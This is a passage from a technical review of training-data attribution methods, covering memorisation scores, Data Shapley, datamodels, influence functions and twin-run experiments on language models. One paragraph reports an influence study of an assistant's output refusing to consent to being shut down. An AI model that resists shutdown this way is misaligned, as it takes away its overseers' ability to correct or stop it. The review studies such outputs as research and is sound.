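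More recently, *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) used a penalty to stop an image model from memorising while it trained on a version of ImageNet with deliberately rare classes. The model failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, while accuracy on larger classes improved in some cases but not others. This fits the theory, but the classes it failed to learn could have as many as 79 images, far more than a single example, and such a strong penalty may have hindered the learning of small classes in other ways. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory, arguing that memorised rare examples can also help with new combinations of features.

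Other work has narrowed the conclusion that memorisation is necessary. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, finds it unclear how closely the theoretical settings resemble typical datasets. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) reviews later theory showing that, for some prediction problems, any sufficiently accurate learner must store nearly everything about many of its examples, including irrelevant details. For other problems, a randomised compression of the trained model can remove the memorisation. Whether memorisation is necessary therefore depends on how it is defined and what form the model takes.

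### Which texts do language models memorise?

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues applied the subset method to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021). They measured the share of a document's tokens that the model predicts correctly from the preceding ones, instead of the probability of a correct label. They took about two million documents from each of three collections: RealNews (news articles), C4 (general web pages) and Wiki40B (Wikipedia). For each collection they trained 400 models of about 112 million weights, each on a random quarter of the documents. Rankings from separate groups of 96 models already agreed closely, so 400 was probably enough.

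Unusual text scored highest, such as passages in capital letters, tables, lists and documents in several languages. One announcement in capitals scored 0.65, meaning that training on it raised accuracy on its tokens by 65 percentage points. News reports of particular events came next, with one about a suspended student scoring 0.28. Pages produced from a template scored very low because the models could learn the same thing from hundreds of similar pages. A stock-options notice, for example, scored 0.04. The hardest texts also scored low because the models couldn't learn them even when trained on them.

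Zhang and colleagues measured influence by comparing the same 400 models' accuracy on validation documents, which none of the models had trained on. For most validation documents, no single training document had a noticeable influence. The exceptions were mostly copies of training documents. One news article appeared in both the training and validation sets under two versions of the same web address, and its influence on the copy was 0.378, the same as its memorisation score. The influence was 0.12 for two websites' versions of a report about a book by Pope Benedict XVI, and 0.04 for two less similarly worded reports of the same turkey recall.

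As with the image results, a high memorisation score doesn't guarantee that an example has much influence on the model's predictions for other examples. Documents with scores above 0.4 had less influence on validation text than those with somewhat lower scores, perhaps because many were low-quality text that didn't help the model predict other text. Zhang and colleagues expected that larger models might show influence between documents with similar meanings but different wording.

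The scores also don't show what a model learns from seeing a document once. They measure the effect of including it in the training set, and each model trained for 60 epochs, so it saw every document in its subset 60 times. The models began to overfit at around the fifth epoch, and memorisation grew with further passes.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) trained much larger models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, on more than 20 billion tokens of C4. They tested whether an attacker could tell if a given text was in a model's training data by comparing the model with many reference models. The attack worked, but in practical settings its score stayed below 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Including one text therefore has a detectable effect on models of this size,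 but the effect is often too small to show reliably whether the text was included.

### Two copies can each score zero

A serious weakness of leave-one-out retraining is that deleting one of two copies of an example may change nothing, as in the earlier comparison with TracIn. Suppose a network classifies a rare kind of image correctly with probability 0.1 if it has trained on no examples of it, and 0.9 if it has trained on one or more. If the training set contains two identical examples of it, each has a leave-one-out influence of zero, but removing both lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) describes the same problem for whole clusters of similar examples.

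The subset method partly avoids this, because it sometimes leaves out the other copy. With subsets of 70%, the second copy is absent 30% of the time, so the first scores 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. This means that the score depends on the size of the subsets:

| Score for one copy | One of two copies | One of five copies |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 |
| Subsets of 70% | 0.24 | 0.006 |
| Subsets of 50% | 0.40 | 0.05 |
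| Subsets of 25% | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Loss from removing every copy | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Real data shows the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues found about 38,000 news articles with at least one near-duplicate in the training set, and among these the memorisation score fell as the number of near-duplicates rose (a correlation of −0.39). They saw this as an advantage because they wanted to distinguish memorising rare details from memorising common text.

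This difference can be a misleading measure of privacy risk, however, because near-duplicates can reduce a record's influence while helping the model reproduce it. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, fine-tuned 1,000 copies of a language model with 1.3 billion weights on random halves of a set of questions and answers. Some answers had no near-duplicates, and others had four, each with one token replaced. Including a unique record lowered the loss on it by 1.41 on average, compared with 0.50 for a record with near-duplicates. But when given the questions, the models reproduced the answers with near-duplicates much more closely. These answers had an average overlap score of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 for unique answers.

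Meeus and colleagues recommend looking at the influence of every training example on a text, not just the text's influence on itself. For unique records, the largest influence was on average nine times the second largest. For records with near-duplicates, the ratio was 1.3. The ratio also revealed real near-duplicates in CIFAR-10.

### Averaging over subsets: Data Shapley and datamodels

If an example's effect depends on what else is in the training set, we could average it over many possible training sets. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) does this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint reward among players. Here the players are training examples and the reward is the model's performance. We could add the training examples one at a time in a random order, retrain after each, and record how much performance improves when a given example is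 added. That example's Data Shapley value is the average improvement over all possible orders.

With two identical examples, whichever is added first gets the full 0.8 and the other gets nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.4, the average over both orders. With five copies, each gets 0.16. These values add up to the total of 0.8, but leave-one-out influences do not. Feldman and Zhang describe their score as closely related to the Shapley value when the subsets contain half the data. Here the scores agree for two copies but not for five, where the subset score is only 0.05. They differ because the Shapley value gives equal weight to training sets of every size, including very small ones that are unlikely to contain another copy.

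Ghorbani and Zou tested the method on datasets with some wrong labels. Checking examples from lowest value to highest found the mislabelled ones early. Checking them in order of leave-one-out value worked reasonably well for logistic regression, but for the other two models it was about as good as checking in random order.

The exact calculation requires training a model on every subset of the data, which means more than a million models for only 20 examples. Ghorbani and Zou instead add the examples in random orders, stopping each time performance is close to that of the full dataset. This still takes many training runs, and their experiments used small datasets or simple models. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* avoids retraining by calculating Shapley values from products of gradients at each training step. The result describes one particular model and relies on approximations like the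 one-step formula in the previous section.

A fair division of credit also isn't a good guide to which examples to keep. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, note that identical examples get identical values, so choosing the highest-valued ones may select several copies of one example and none of another. In one test that selected ten examples from ten groups of images, the examples with the highest Shapley values covered 6.0 groups on average. A method that took into account the examples already chosen when choosing each new one covered 9.7.

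Datamodels use random subsets to predict what would happen if someone removed any chosen group of examples. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. For each test image, they then fitted a linear formula,

predicted output = constant + sum of the weights of the training examples present,

where the output is the network's raw score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one. The fitting procedure favours formulas in which most weights are zero. To predict the effect of removing some examples, one simply adds up their weights.

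This worked surprisingly well, given how complicated neural network training is. Ilyas and colleagues removed groups of 10 to 1,280 images from the full training set, retrained, and found a correlation of 0.96 between the predicted and actual changes. They also used the formulas to search for the smallest group whose removal would make the network misclassify a given test image. For about half of the test images, removing about 200 to 250 chosen images, or half a percent of the training set, was enough. For a fifth of them, removing fewer than 40 was enough. So a prediction may depend heavily on a small group of examples even when no single one of them matters much.

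A linear formula still can't represent duplicates exactly. In the earlier example, a datamodel fitted on random halves would give each of two copies a weight of 0.4. It would correctly predict a loss of 0.8 from removing both, but it would also predict a loss of 0.4 from removing one, when the true loss is zero.

Each of the 300,000 networks took 17 seconds to train on one processor, for a total of about 59 days of processor time. That many runs is feasible for networks trained on small photographs, but Zhang and colleagues considered it infeasible for language models, even of the modest size they studied.

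## Can influence functions estimate that difference without retraining?

An influence function uses a single trained model to estimate the effect of removing a training example. It gives the rate at which the trained weights would change if the example counted slightly more or less, and we extrapolate from that rate to full removal. Statisticians introduced influence functions in the 1970s for small models, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning. The same trained model yields an estimate for every training example, which makes the method attractive when a model is too expensive to train twice.

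### Deriving the formula

Suppose training has found the weights θ that minimise the average loss over n examples. The average gradient is zero there, because otherwise a small step could still lower the loss. Now give one example z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises

average loss + ε × loss on z.

The minimum moves by some small amount Δ, and the gradient of this new objective must be zero at the new minimum. For small Δ, the average gradient there is approximately HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average loss. Each entry gives the rate at which the gradient for one weight changes as another weight changes. The gradient of z also changes slightly between the two minima, but this adds only a term in ε × Δ, which is small enough to ignore. This leaves

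HΔ + ε g(z) ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ g(z),

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H. As in the one-step formula, the dot product with g(z′) turns a movement of the weights into a change in the loss on another example z′. Per unit of ε, the loss on z′ therefore changes by

−g(z′) · H⁻¹ g(z).

Each example already has a weight of 1/n in the average loss, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n:

L(z′; S without z) − L(z′; S) ≈ (1/n) g(z′) · H⁻¹ g(z).

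The left side is the leave-one-out influence defined earlier, so a positive value again means that training on z helped with z′.

The right side is the one-step formula with H⁻¹/n in place of the learning rate. The Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data. In directions of high curvature, moving the weights would raise the loss on many other examples, so removing z moves them only a little. In flatter directions, the same movement raises the loss less, so the weights move further. Koh and Liang describe this as the other examples' resistance to the removal. They tested the Hessian's importance on a logistic regression model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Every training image of a 7 seemed to help the model classify a test image of a 7 when they left the Hessian out, but many of those 7s turned out to be harmful when they included it.

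### A one-weight example

With a one-weight model, we can easily compare the influence estimate with the exact effect of removing an example. The model predicts y as wx, and its loss is half the squared error. The training set has four examples (x, y): (1, 4), (1, 2), (2, 3) and (2, 4). The best weight is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x², which is 20/10 = 2. The Hessian is a single number, the average of x², which is 2.5.

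The gradient of the loss on (1, 4) is −x(y − wx) = −2, so the formula predicts that removing this example will change the weight by (1/4) × (−2/2.5) = −0.2. The exact weight after removal is 16/9 ≈ 1.778, a change of −0.222. The table also shows the effect on a new example, (1, 3), whose loss under the full model is 0.5.

| Example removed | Estimated weight | Exact weight | Estimated change in loss on (1, 3) | Exact change |
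|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | 1.800 | 1.778 | +0.200 | +0.247 |
| (1, 2) | 2.000 | 2.000 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 3) | 2.200 | 2.333 | −0.200 | −0.278 |
| (2, 4) | 2.000 | 2.000 | 0 | 0 |

The estimates have the right signs but are too small, especially for (2, 3), because the formula uses the curvature of the full dataset, and removing an example also removes its share of that curvature. In this model, the estimated change in the weight equals the exact change multiplied by 1 − x²/Σx², which is 0.9 for (1, 4) and 0.6 for (2, 3). With a hundred copies of every example, the factor for removing one copy of (2, 3) would be 0.996. In large datasets, the loss of curvature is rarely the main problem unless an example is very unusual.

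### Inverting the Hessian

A model with p weights has a Hessian with p² entries. For the smallest GPT-2, that is about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ numbers, or about 60 petabytes at four bytes each. Inverting the Hessian directly would take on the order of p³ operations.

Koh and Liang avoid ever writing H down. They calculate H⁻¹g(z′) once for each query z′ and then take its dot product with the gradient of each training example. An iterative procedure can find H⁻¹g(z′) using only products of H with a vector, each of which takes about as long as a gradient. For a single weight with curvature h, the procedure is the series

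1/h = 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + …

With h = 0.5, the running total is 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and it approaches 2. In a network, this calculation often takes thousands of iterations per query.

The inverse of H may not exist, because a large network usually has directions in which the training loss is flat. Before training has converged, the loss may also have directions with negative curvature. The standard remedy is damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. In a direction with curvature 0.001, the inverse multiplies the gradient by 1,000 without damping and by about 91 with λ = 0.01. Researchers often also replace H with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which treats the network's outputs as linear in its weights near the trained model and never has negative curvature for the usual losses.

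Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used a further approximation to reach models with 52 billion weights. Its name is eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or EK-FAC, and it works as follows:

1. Treat the layers as independent, which replaces one enormous matrix with a separate block for each layer.
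2. Build each block from two small matrices. These describe the two pieces of each token's gradient, the layer's input and its error signal. If the two pieces are statistically independent, the block follows from the average products among inputs and the average products among error signals. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has 10¹² entries, while the small matrices have 10⁶ each.
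3. Use the small matrices to find a set of directions (eigenvectors) that the curvature does not mix. Then measure the average squared gradient along each direction, which corrects some of the error from assuming independence.
4. To apply the inverse, express a gradient in these directions, divide each component by its curvature plus λ, and convert the result back.

The fitting only has to be done once for all queries. The main remaining work is computing the gradients of the training texts, which don't depend on the query. Grosse and colleagues therefore compressed the query gradients so that hundreds fit in memory, and compared each training gradient with all of them at once. They could still search only a fraction of the pretraining data, and they used only the weights in the multilayer perceptron layers.

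### What the formula estimates in a deep network

The derivation assumes that training reached a unique minimum, that the loss curves upward from it in every direction, and that removing the example is a small change. Logistic regression meets these conditions if training also penalises large weights. Koh and Liang tested the estimates for logistic regression on MNIST, with 55,000 training images. They took the 500 images with the largest estimated influence on a misclassified test image, retrained without each one, and found that the predicted and actual changes matched closely.

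They also showed that such estimates can diagnose a faulty dataset. From the records of 20,000 diabetic patients, they removed 20 of the 24 children. Three of the remaining four had returned to hospital after discharge. A model trained on the remaining data made many mistakes on children in the test set. For one such child, the formula ranked the four remaining children as 30 to 40 times more influential than any other patient. The model's weights had not revealed the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child.

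Deep networks break the first two assumptions. Engineers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and many settings of the weights fit the data about equally well, so the random starting weights affect which setting training finds. Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes for an image network that had not converged, but it had only 2,616 weights, and they retrained it from its trained weights rather than from scratch.

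The choice of starting point matters a great deal. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the discrepancy between influence estimates and retraining from scratch into five parts:

- The warm-start gap arises because retraining from the original random weights can end at a different solution from retraining from the trained ones.
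- The proximity gap comes from damping, which has the same effect as a penalty on moving away from the trained weights.
- The non-convergence gap arises when the original model was still improving. Further training then changes its weights even if no example is missing.
- The linearisation error comes from extending the response to a tiny change in weight to full removal.
- The solver error comes from inverting the Hessian only approximately.

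In the neural networks they tested, the first three parts were much larger than the last two. The formula was therefore calculating something fairly accurately, but that something was not the effect of retraining. Bae and colleagues call it the proximal Bregman response. It describes how a trained model's weights would change if we reduced its fit to z while disturbing its other predictions and its weights as little as possible. More precisely, the new weights minimise

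change in predictions on the training data − ε × loss on z + (λ/2) × squared distance from the trained weights.

With the usual loss, the first term amounts to training the model to reproduce its own earlier predictions, so the existing model is the starting optimum, whether or not it had converged.

To test this, Bae and colleagues removed random examples one at a time from small MNIST training sets. They compared the influence estimates with the change in test loss under three procedures. The table shows the rank correlations.

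| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The experiments removed only 20 examples per network, so the individual correlations with retraining from scratch are rough, but none is much above zero. The influence estimates may still be useful for finding mislabelled examples, because a model's current fit to a wrong label is informative regardless of how the label affected training. But they are a poor guide to what would have happened if the model had never seen the example. For instance, if an example seen early in training led the network to develop a new feature, a calculation around the final weights would probably miss that effect.

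Grosse and colleagues therefore checked EK-FAC against the proximal Bregman response. On small networks and on a language model with 810 million weights, EK-FAC was about as accurate as the iterative method and much faster, and both did better than plain dot products of gradients. They then looked for the pretraining texts that most influenced particular outputs, including an assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For this refusal, the top 20 texts for the 810-million-weight model shared short strings of words with the query but had little to do with its meaning. The top texts for the 52-billion-weight model included a science-fiction scene in which a lonely computer pleads with a departing crew.

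Estimated influence was usually spread over many texts rather than concentrated in a few, and it was sensitive to word order. A text relating two phrases had a large estimated influence only if the phrases appeared in the same order as in the query and its answer, and almost none if the order was reversed. Nobody retrained the 52-billion-weight model to check these estimates.

### Differentiating through the training run

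Unrolled differentiation gets closer to real retraining by following an example's effect through every training step. If a step on z changes the weights slightly, the next step starts from a different point, so its gradient is different. For one weight with constant curvature h, each later step multiplies the earlier change by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate. With h = 2.5 and η = 0.1, this factor is 0.75, and about 6% of the change remains after ten steps.

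If every step uses the whole dataset, z pushes the weight at every step. In a long run, the surviving effects of those pushes add up to

0.1 × (1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + …) = 0.4 = 1/2.5,

times the gradient of z divided by n. This is the influence function again. In a real network, the curvature changes, the run stops early, and z appears only at certain steps. Unrolled differentiation takes these details into account, but it requires retracing the whole run.

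*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) introduces SOURCE, a version that takes less computation. It divides the run into segments and treats the gradients and curvature as roughly constant within each, so it needs only a few checkpoints (six in the experiments). Because each segment gets its own calculation, SOURCE can distinguish examples seen early in training from those seen near the end, which an ordinary influence function cannot do.

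*MAGIC* calculates the exact derivative of the final output with respect to each example's weight in training, without this approximation. It builds on *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which made such derivatives practical for models with up to 2 billion weights. The data order and starting weights stay fixed, so the result describes one model rather than the average over seeds. Each query requires a pass back through the training run, although *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) extends the method to many queries at once.

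Even an exact derivative only predicts the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight. It can predict the effect of removing the example only if training responds smoothly, so that doubling a small change in the weight roughly doubles the effect. Many standard training procedures do not respond this way, and users of MAGIC may have to modify them first.

Deng and colleagues also ran their single-example test on Llama 3.2-1B, a language model with a billion weights, as they fine-tuned it on instructions. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, correcting for the AdamW training rule raised the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects from 0.330 to 0.665. At 6 × 10⁻⁶, the correlation with the correction was only 0.276.

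Deng and colleagues also derived a way to predict the size of the remaining error without retraining. Its predictions correlated with the actual size of the error at 0.83 to 0.89, so a user could identify the least reliable estimates in advance. For choosing training data, they found that predicting effects only a few steps ahead often worked as well as or better than predicting them to the end of the run.

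### Random projections and random seeds

Another approach makes the curvature matrix small enough to invert by shortening the gradients. *TRAK* (2023) trains several models on random subsets of the data. For each model, it multiplies every example's gradient by a matrix of random numbers, which reduces millions of entries to a few thousand while roughly preserving dot products. It then treats the network as a logistic regression with these shortened gradients as inputs and estimates the effect of leaving out each example. Averaging the estimates over the models reduces the effect of the seed.

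But the shrinking can lose a lot of information. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) tested the approximations separately. Treating the model as linear preserved the ranking fairly well, and the lists of most and least influential examples overlapped with the correct ones by about 75% to 80%. Projection distorted the ranking more. With 1,350 numbers per gradient, the method picked the correct top example in 68% of cases, but with 450 it did so in only 26%.

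Mlodozeniec and colleagues study how an example changes the distribution of models trained with different random seeds. They show that influence functions arise in this setting as a limit of unrolled differentiation, without the usual assumption that the loss is convex (shaped like a single bowl). This gives the formula a clearer meaning for deep networks, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular approximation of the Hessian is accurate.

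### Why groups are easier to predict than single examples

Researchers usually test these methods with the linear datamodelling score. They choose many random subsets of the training data and retrain the model on each. For each query, they predict every retrained model's output by adding up the influence estimates for the examples in its subset. The score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs across the subsets, averaged over queries.

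*MAGIC* scored 0.96 for an image network trained on CIFAR-10, where each subset left out a random 1% of the images. The best earlier method scored about 0.25. In a similar test on the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions, *MAGIC* scored 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. These are very good results, but 1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, so the CIFAR-10 test doesn't directly measure how well the method estimates the effect of a single example.

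Removing 500 examples produces a much clearer signal than removing one. Suppose the examples' effects on a query vary with a standard deviation of s and simply add up, and that retraining adds noise with a standard deviation of 10s. The total effect of k randomly chosen examples then has a standard deviation of about s√k. Even a perfect method can only reach a correlation of

1/√(1 + 100/k),

which is 0.10 for single examples and 0.91 for groups of 500. *MAGIC* fixes the seed to remove this noise, although Speck and Shepard's experiment shows that changing one row can still move the final weights a long way.

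A high score for groups is also weak evidence that a method is accurate for a typical example, because a few very influential examples may determine the score. Suppose 1% of examples have effects 30 times as large as the rest. A method that estimated those effects correctly and assigned zero to everything else would still reach a correlation of about 0.95. That may be enough for finding the most important examples, but it is less useful for measuring what a particular page or photograph contributed.

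### Recent tests on language models

Methods that accurately measure the same thing should agree on how to rank training examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. The methods used gradients, the model's internal activations, embeddings from a separate model, or overlapping words. Methods of the same kind agreed moderately, while methods of different kinds agreed little, and by an amount that depended on the task. The comparison doesn't establish which ranking was right, but it shows that the choice of method can greatly change the ranking.

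In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence estimates could identify the training sentences that taught a model a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained the property. They then tested the estimates in cases where only the model trained with those sentences had learned the property.

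Each grammar question used a pair of sentences, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Sindlinger and colleagues ranked five million training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version than the incorrect one. For the largest models, the best results from three gradient-based methods were as follows:

| Property | Share of the top ten sentences that contained it |
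|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there are" | up to 86% |
| Word order in questions | up to 51% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negation | up to 51% |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | up to 30% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain text | up to 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | up to 26% |

The target sentences were a small part of the data, so these results are far better than chance. K-FAC, a version of EK-FAC without the last correction, did best on grammar, and gradient similarity without any curvature did worst overall. But BM25, a standard search formula based on matching words, found the reflexives perfectly and tied with the best gradient method on question word order. It did worse than that on everything else.

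In the Wikipedia model, only 19% of the sentences K-FAC ranked highest for a fact mentioned both of its entities, such as a city and its country, while 66% mentioned just one. Sentences that mention one entity aren't necessarily mistakes, because a model that often sees "Paris" may become more likely to answer "Paris" to any question about capitals. A retrieval test cannot distinguish this indirect effect from an error, so the next step is to remove the sentences and retrain.

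Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, did this for 15 grammatical phenomena. They trained five models of about 67 million weights on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and used EK-FAC to rank the sentences by estimated influence. For each phenomenon, they set aside every sentence a filter had identified as a direct example. They then removed the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained with the same starting weights and data order. For comparison, they removed the same number of random sentences with similar lengths and word frequencies.

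Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more for every phenomenon in all five models. The extra fall ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing them also lowered accuracy more than removing sentences chosen by BM25. The damage was fairly specific. Accuracy on a phenomenon fell by a median of 11.4 points when its own influential sentences were missing, but by only 0.3 points when those for another phenomenon were. This is strong evidence that influence functions can find text that matters, including text that no obvious search would have found. It provides little evidence about individual sentences, since 12 points spread over 60,000 sentences averages 0.0002 points each.

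The formula also allows a shortcut, because it gives the same value if z and z′ swap places. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train the model briefly towards and then away from a piece of its own output, and look for the training texts whose losses change most. They then took one further training step on the top-ranked text and measured the relative change in the probability of the output. In a small model trained on Wikipedia, the average change was 134%, compared with 1.6% for a random text but 159% for the text BM25 ranked first. In a retraining check with only four outputs from a model trained on books, removing the texts their method ranked highest raised the loss more than removing those ranked highest by BM25 or two other methods.

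Results in fine-tuning are less encouraging. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* used EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples by their influence on whether four language models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, declined to answer unanswerable questions. It then deleted the 2.5% of examples at each end of the ranking, or doubled their weight, and retrained the models with the same data order. The effects were inconsistent, no better than those of changing random examples, and sometimes opposite to the prediction. Replacing the answers in the same examples had much larger effects.

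The largest model showed the same pattern for refusing harmful requests. The table gives its scores on HarmBench, a collection of such requests. A higher score means more refusals, and the model scored 0.841 without any intervention. "Helpful" examples are those that the estimates linked to more refusals, and "harmful" examples are those linked to fewer.

| Change to the selected examples | Helpful examples | Harmful examples | Random examples |
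|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite the answers as refusals | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite the answers to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the helpful examples should have increased refusals, but it slightly reduced them, and doubling the weight of the harmful ones had the opposite effect. These results count against the formula, which predicts the effect of such changes in weight. Rewriting an answer changes the example's gradient, and the original estimate does not cover that change. The rewriting results show that the ranking identified examples for which a different answer would have had a large effect. This is useful, but it does not measure what the model learned from the original answer.

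The results may differ from those of the grammar experiment because the models started from different points. Dai and colleagues trained small models from scratch for 40 epochs, so each removed sentence would otherwise have affected training 40 times, and little else could replace it. A model being fine-tuned has already learned from pretraining when to refuse, and many of the remaining examples may teach much the same thing as the removed ones. If so, deleting 2.5% of the examples would change little even if the ranking were perfect.

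## How long does a language model keep what it saw once?

A web page may appear only once in a pretraining run, followed by thousands of training steps on other text. The most direct way to measure how much the model retains from that page at the end of training is a twin run, which repeats the original with the same seed and data except for the example under study. The few existing twin runs show that a language model learns a little from a single exposure, and that much of this fades as training continues.

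### One passage in one row

Speck and Shepard used twin runs to follow a single passage. They trained 32 copies of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch, with eight seeds in each of four conditions. At step 200 of 9,536, when the learning rate had just reached its peak, they replaced one row of the batch. In three of the conditions, the new row contained a 194-token passage:

- a true account of Jimmie Nicol, who briefly stood in for Ringo Starr as the Beatles' drummer in 1964, and whose full name occurs four times in the training data;
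- an invented account of a Beatles session pianist called Gizmo Harrington, whose name never occurs there;
- random keyboard characters.

In the remaining condition, the twin, the original row stayed in place. The four runs with each seed had identical weights up to step 199. The two prose passages each changed the batch's gradient by about 2.2%.

The obvious way to measure memory of a passage is to compare the run that trained on it with its twin. But the new row also held 830 tokens of other text, and replacing a row disturbs later training in ways that have little to do with the passage. By the end, the runs in one condition differed from their twins by 0.052 nats on a passage they had never trained on. Speck and Shepard therefore compared the two prose conditions with each other:

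memory of the Nicol passage = loss on it in the Harrington run − loss on it in the Nicol run,

and the reverse for the Harrington passage. With the same seed, these two runs differ only in the 194 tokens, so the subtraction removes whatever the injected runs have in common.

| | Invented passage | True passage |
|---|---|---|
| Memory after 50 steps, nats per token | 0.0389 | 0.0437 |
| The same over all 194 tokens | 10.9 bits | 12.2 bits |
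| Memory at the final step, nats per token | 0.0095 | −0.0093 |
| p-value at the final step | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Minimum detectable effect at the final step | 0.0249 | 0.0792 |

The figures in nats must be averages per token, because they rose by about a third when restricted to the 105 to 113 tokens that carry content. A sum would normally have fallen. A gain of 10.9 bits means the model gave the whole passage about 1,900 times the probability it would otherwise have had, though any particular 194-token text starts with a tiny probability. After 50 steps, the effect had the same sign for all eight seeds.

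The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting. For the invented passage, the effect after 50 steps was 1.6 times this minimum, so the experiment would probably have detected it at the end if it had not shrunk. Some of the effect may still have remained, because the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the final effect of about −0.009 to 0.028 nats, and the upper end is 70% of the effect at 50 steps.

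The evidence of forgetting is much weaker for the true passage. Its minimum detectable effect at the end was nearly twice the effect after 50 steps, so the experiment could easily have missed the effect even if the model had forgotten nothing. Neither final result showed a detectable effect, but an effect may still have been present in both cases.

### Far apart in weights, close in loss

While memory of the passage faded, the model's weights kept moving away from its twin's. With the invented passage, the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights was 1.4 at step 249, 8.7 at step 299, 220 at step 5,049 and 237 at the end. Averaged over all three kinds of passage, the final distance was 235, or 44% of the 533 between twins with different seeds. A slight difference can grow for thousands of steps because each change in the weights alters the next gradient. The row's content made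 little difference, as the other two passages, including the random characters, produced distances within 2% of the invented passage's at every step.

Weight distance is a poor guide to behaviour because different weights can produce the same predictions. Take a tiny network with two internal units and the output

max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x).

The network computes the absolute value of x with weights (1, −1) and also with weights (−1, 1), which swap the roles of its units. These two sets of weights are 2.83 apart, and halfway between them, at (0, 0), the output is always zero. Two large networks with different seeds also tend to arrange their units differently, which increases the distance between their weights without making their predictions less alike.

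Speck and Shepard's other measure, the loss barrier, depends on what lies between two models. They moved in a straight line from one set of final weights to the other and measured the loss on held-out text at 21 points. If L is that loss and α is the fraction of the way from weights θ to weights θ′, then

barrier = the largest value of L((1 − α)θ + αθ′) − [(1 − α)L(θ) + αL(θ′)].

The square brackets contain the loss we would expect if it changed evenly from one end to the other. The barrier was 0.148 nats between an injected run and its twin, which is 3% of the 4.93 nats between twins with different seeds, as mentioned earlier. The injected run had moved a long way but stayed within the same broad region of low loss.

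The barrier is still only an indirect measure of behaviour. In the tiny network, two models with identical predictions have a high barrier between them, because averaging their weights destroys the function. Seed-to-seed barriers may be high partly for this reason, and Speck and Shepard also note that theirs is near the top of the loss's possible range. The gap between 44% and 3% is therefore a convincing reason not to use weight distance, but the exact ratio between them means little. Speck and Shepard's main planned test compared the barriers left by the true and invented passages. These differed by 0.007 nats, well below the minimum detectable effect of 0.032.

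The experiment covers one model size, one collection of text, one injection step and one pair of prose passages. More seeds would not show whether other passages behave the same way. The true passage also had the more familiar subject, so the experiment can't separate truth from familiarity. Since the passage appeared 2% of the way through training, the model had almost the whole run to forget it.

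### Thousands of documents in a larger model

A later experiment used many documents instead of many seeds. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) reran an official training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI. This stage, called mid-training, follows the main pretraining and covers 50 billion tokens while the learning rate falls to zero. Banaei and colleagues matched 7,814 pairs of documents on source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random. The twin was a model the institute had already released, trained with the same seed and data order.

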